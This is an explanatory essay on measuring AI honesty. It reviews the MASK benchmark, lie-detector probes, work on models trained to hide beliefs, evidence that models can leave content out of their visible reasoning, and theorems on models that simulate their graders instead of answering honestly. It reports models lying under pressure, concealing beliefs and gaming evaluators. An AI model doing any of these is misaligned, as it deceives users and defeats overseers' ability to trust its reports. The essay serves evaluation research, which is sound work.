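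## Using model probabilities to judge honesty

A model's false statement is a lie only if the model believed it was false. If a shop's chat assistant tells a customer that a jacket is machine-washable and the jacket shrinks in the wash, the statement was false, but the assistant lied only if it believed the jacket wasn't machine-washable. An evaluator therefore needs a separate estimate of what the model believed, and the verdict on its honesty can be no more reliable than that estimate.

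### How MASK tells lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present a test of honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the receiver to accept as true. They object that developers often present accuracy tests as honesty tests, so a model looks more honest merely because it knows more facts.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

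1. The program gives the model a pressure prompt, which a person wrote so that a false answer would serve some goal. Such a prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of an official who wants the poverty rate to look low.
2. The program asks the model about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two indirect questions, whose answers should fit the first three.
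3. A second language model reads each reply and records which answer it commits to, if any. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.

Evasive statements and inconsistent answers to the neutral questions have their own categories and don't count as lies. In one of the six types of example, the prompt supplies the relevant fact, so the program skips the neutral questions.

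Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before, and the table shows four of them. The "any of ten" column gives the share of examples on which a model lied at least once in ten runs of the same pressure prompt.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lie in any of ten | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
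| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). But the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by having no consistent beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B told the fewest lies, yet when it had a belief and made a definite statement, it lied 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the negative correlation weakened, and with ten runs per prompt it disappeared. The results are good evidence that knowing more doesn't make a model honest, but weak evidence that larger models are less honest.

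The researchers also checked MASK's automatic verdicts against 150 examples they had labeled by hand, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They then asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lying. This second check is not fully independent, because it relies on another direct question to the same model.

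Ren and colleagues accept that people dispute whether language models have beliefs, and defend a modest notion of belief. They count an answer as a belief if the model gives it without pressure and it fits the model's answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. They cite evidence that models store facts and use them across many prompts, and that a network trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal record of the board. In their own data, larger models passed the consistency checks more often. This defense is close to interpretationism, but three to five answers about one fact are a very small sample of behavior.

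### When the neutral answer is a poor guide to belief

Training can shape a model's neutral answers as easily as its answers under pressure. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to act on a hidden belief that the user is a woman. One model used feminine forms when asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, but said it had no information when asked directly whether it thought the user was male or female. MASK's neutral questions would elicit no belief from this model, so a denial under pressure wouldn't count as a lie. The translation is more revealing because the model has to use the belief without being asked about it.

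Training can also change the belief itself. If engineers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may still believe otherwise, it may come to believe what it says, or it may learn the words as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

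Unstable answers cause a different problem, because a chance change of answer can be counted as a lie. Suppose a model answers yes to a question in 70% of fresh conversations. If it is asked three times without pressure, all three answers will be yes 34% of the time and no 3% of the time. In the remaining 63%, MASK's consistency check would record no belief. Suppose also that pressure has no effect, so the answer under pressure is yes 70% of the time too. That answer will still contradict a recorded belief in about 12% of all cases. MASK's two indirect questions should lower this figure, but repeated runs make a chance contradiction more likely. An answer that flips by chance once in 20 runs has a 40% chance of flipping at least once in ten. An evaluator can measure the problem by asking the neutral question once more and counting how often the new answer would have been counted as a lie.

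A model may give the same answer consistently while being only moderately confident in it. If its credence in yes is 0.6 and it always gives its best guess, it will say yes every time the question is asked neutrally. If it then says no under pressure, MASK counts this as a lie, just as it would if the credence in yes were 0.99, even though the model's credence in no was 0.4. If the model instead claims that "all scientific evidence indicates" that the answer is yes, MASK counts the claim as honest because it matches the neutral answer, so the method can't detect a model that exaggerates its confidence.

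Other tests share these limits because they identify lies in a similar way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and the model got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

### One answer and three estimates of belief

Suppose the shop's assistant told the customer, "Certainly, yes." The evaluator then asks the assistant about the jacket in neutral conversations. It writes a probability of 60%, gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.95, and answers yes in seven of ten samples.

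The evaluator needs two thresholds to judge a statement made with "certainly". The statement is honest if the model's probability for it is at or above the upper threshold, a lie if it is below the lower one, and an overstatement otherwise. The table gives the verdicts under four rules.

| Rule | Written, 0.60 | Sampled, 0.70 | Token, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest if yes is the likelier answer | Honest | Honest | Honest |
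| Honest from 0.90, lie below 0.50 | Overstated | Overstated | Honest |
| Honest from 0.95, lie below 0.65 | Lie | Overstated | Honest |
| Honest from 0.99, lie below 0.75 | Lie | Lie | Overstated |

MASK in effect applies the first rule whenever the neutral answers agree. Under the other rules, the word "certainly" also matters, because it makes the statement a claim about the assistant's confidence as well as about the jacket. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 thinks the jacket is probably washable, so it isn't lying about the jacket, but it is misrepresenting how sure it is. The natural lower threshold for the claim about the jacket is 0.5, because below that the assistant thinks the claim is more likely false than true. The thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 suit an evaluator who also counts gross exaggeration as lying. The upper threshold is partly a matter of convention, since people use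 "certainly" loosely.

The evidence for each number also matters. With seven yeses in ten samples, the underlying rate is so uncertain that any of the three verdicts is possible under the second rule. With 70 yeses in 100, the rate would probably lie between about 60% and 79%, and the verdict under that rule would be "overstated" anywhere in that range. More samples don't help with the token probability, which may be high only because the assistant always names the more likely answer.

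### Sincere overconfidence and dishonest reports

A report that doesn't match the facts may be sincere. The gap between a model's average report and its accuracy has two parts:

report − accuracy = (report − credence) + (credence − accuracy)

The first bracketed term is the model's misreporting of its own credence, and the second is the error in that credence. Suppose three assistants each answer questions about 100 jackets and each gets 60 of the jackets right.

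| Assistant | Report | Credence | Misreporting | Error in credence | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere but overconfident | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Dishonest | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Insincerely modest | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The first two assistants get the same score on a calibration test, and the last one passes, although it misreports its credence by as much as the dishonest one does. To tell the three apart, the evaluator needs evidence of their credences other than their reports. For example, if the shop let each assistant set aside money for refunds, the two with a credence of 0.95 would set aside enough for about five refunds per 100 jackets, and the one with a credence of 0.60 would set aside enough for about 40.

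### Trying to read beliefs from internal values

An evaluator who distrusts everything a model writes might look for the belief inside the network instead. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B. One kind, which learns from labeled sentences, failed on negations. Adding 550 negated sentences about companies and the original, un-negated science facts to its training data raised its accuracy on negated science facts only to between 53% and 60%.

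The second kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022. The probe reads the internal values for a sentence and for its negation, gives them the numbers p⁺ and p⁻, and learns to lower the loss

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is lowest when the two numbers add up to 1, as coherent credences should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the loss fell almost to zero, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At one layer of the network, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.99 and sentences with one an average of 0.01. It had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to minimize both terms.

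Even if a CCS probe did find truth, its output couldn't be read as a credence, because the training loss is lower for more extreme outputs however unsure the language model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. The probe's output is therefore degenerate in the same way as the output of a head that training drives to an extreme.

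Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that applies to accurate probes. A forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips. Her forecasts contain information from him, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his original tips. A probe similarly turns a model's internal values into whatever numbers lower the probe's own loss, so even accurate numbers must meet the use condition to count as the model's beliefs.

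### Later replies and newer lie detectors

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failure on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this by comparing Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. If so, the result for LLaMA 30B would be a poor guide to stronger models.

Another difficulty, less likely to go away as models improve, is that a probe trained only where a model answers truthfully could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two are always the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which such a model then answered untruthfully. Probes on the middle layers usually still showed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the false output, so an evaluator would get different verdicts from different layers. *Truth-value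 judgment in language models* (2024) adds that a probe may pick up what is true from a perspective other than the model's own. Role-play makes this problem acute, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters that contradict the facts.

Cooney and colleagues ran a broader comparison of four detectors. Two were probes, a third used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions, and the fourth was a language model that read the tested model's visible reasoning. They first tested the detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that led the models to lie about trivia. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, which fits the suggestion that the model being tested matters.

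They then tested 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Chance is 0.5. For the probes and the token-probability detector, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

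To show that a detector catches lies, researchers must first select cases where the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help alongside other evidence. Even a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would raise many false alarms when lies are rare. If it caught 85% of lies and cleared 85% of honest answers, then among 1,000 answers with 50 lies, it would flag about 43 lies and 143 honest answers.

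Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable source. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning showed. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that control. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still find this hard over very long stretches of reasoning, and the tests don't show how often models do it without being told. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds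 that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

### Training a model to report what it knows

If evaluators can't read a model's beliefs reliably, engineers might train the model to report them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge ("latent" means hidden from the people asking). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates it formally. The goal is a training method that produces a capable model that answers honestly, even about facts its trainers can't check.

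In their terms, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. If a football referee trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, he is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. Likewise, a plain "yes" about the jacket is honest if the model's credence in that answer is 0.6. Friedl and colleagues note that honesty needs a different definition when a question asks for a credence. It also needs a different definition when the answer is "certainly, yes".

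Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Trainers might therefore try to get honest answers by rewarding true ones, but they can reward only the answers they judge to be true. Suppose a model learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer grades it on 1,000 examples. The model could learn to say whether the code is correct, or it could learn to say what the engineer will conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second policy simulating the evaluator.

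If the engineer judges every example correctly, honesty and simulating the engineer both score 1,000, so the scores don't favor either policy. The two policies give different answers only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer instead misses such bugs in 50 of the training examples, simulating the engineer still scores 1,000, but honesty scores only 950.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general result for each case. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, then every model that does as well as possible under all variations of its environment simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method that does not favor some equally capable models over others may produce a simulator instead of an honest model.

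The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training methods start from a particular pretrained model and find some solutions more easily than others, though the theorem doesn't establish whether this helps honesty. It also doesn't rule out methods that reward a model for its internal values as well as its behavior. The first theorem is more worrying in practice because human graders make predictable mistakes.

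Asking for a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because the reward still depends on the grader's verdict. Suppose the model's credence that some code is correct is 0.3, but the engineer grading it has a 0.9 probability of approving it. Reporting 0.9 then gives an expected Brier loss of 0.09, while honestly reporting 0.3 gives 0.45. Correcting for the engineer's average error rates would fail here, because the model has learned which bugs the engineer overlooks.

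Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from the theory of scoring rules, partly because they say no rule elicits the most probable value. That is true for continuous quantities but not for a finite list of answers, and they rely on this exception themselves when they argue that rewarding truth favors the best guess. Their more important distinction is that an auction or a scoring rule rewards honesty in the report being made, while a model in everyday use typically gets no reward for its answer. Any honesty it shows must therefore carry over from training.

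### Rules for evaluators

1. Name the readout. An evaluator should state which number stands for the model's belief, which prompt produced it and how many samples it rests on, and should set the thresholds before seeing the results. For the jacket, "the assistant lied" would become "the assistant said 'certainly' but wrote 60% in a neutral conversation".

2. Check the number against decisions. For example, the evaluator could tell the assistant to offer a free replacement only if it is at least 80% sure that a jacket is washable. At a credence of 0.6 or 0.7 it should refuse, and at 0.95 it should make the offer. One choice may be a matter of chance, so the check needs many similar cases. If a model might be hiding a belief, the evaluator should add tasks that require the belief without mentioning it, as the French translation does.

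3. Report borderline cases separately. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements count as lies on every readout, and another 150 count as lies on some readouts but not others. The evaluator should publish both figures, since neither 200 nor 350 alone describes the result. The report should also say how often a repeated neutral answer would have counted as a lie by chance.

4. Don't use a number as evidence of belief if engineers trained the model to produce it for the same grader. Suppose the code model says "correct", reports 90%, and the engineer approves. The statement and the number agree because both predict the engineer, so the model would look honest even if its credence were 0.3. The evaluator needs a readout that training didn't reward, checked on cases where someone can establish the truth without relying on that grader. The same caution applies to visible reasoning if engineers have rewarded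 the model for reasoning that looks honest.
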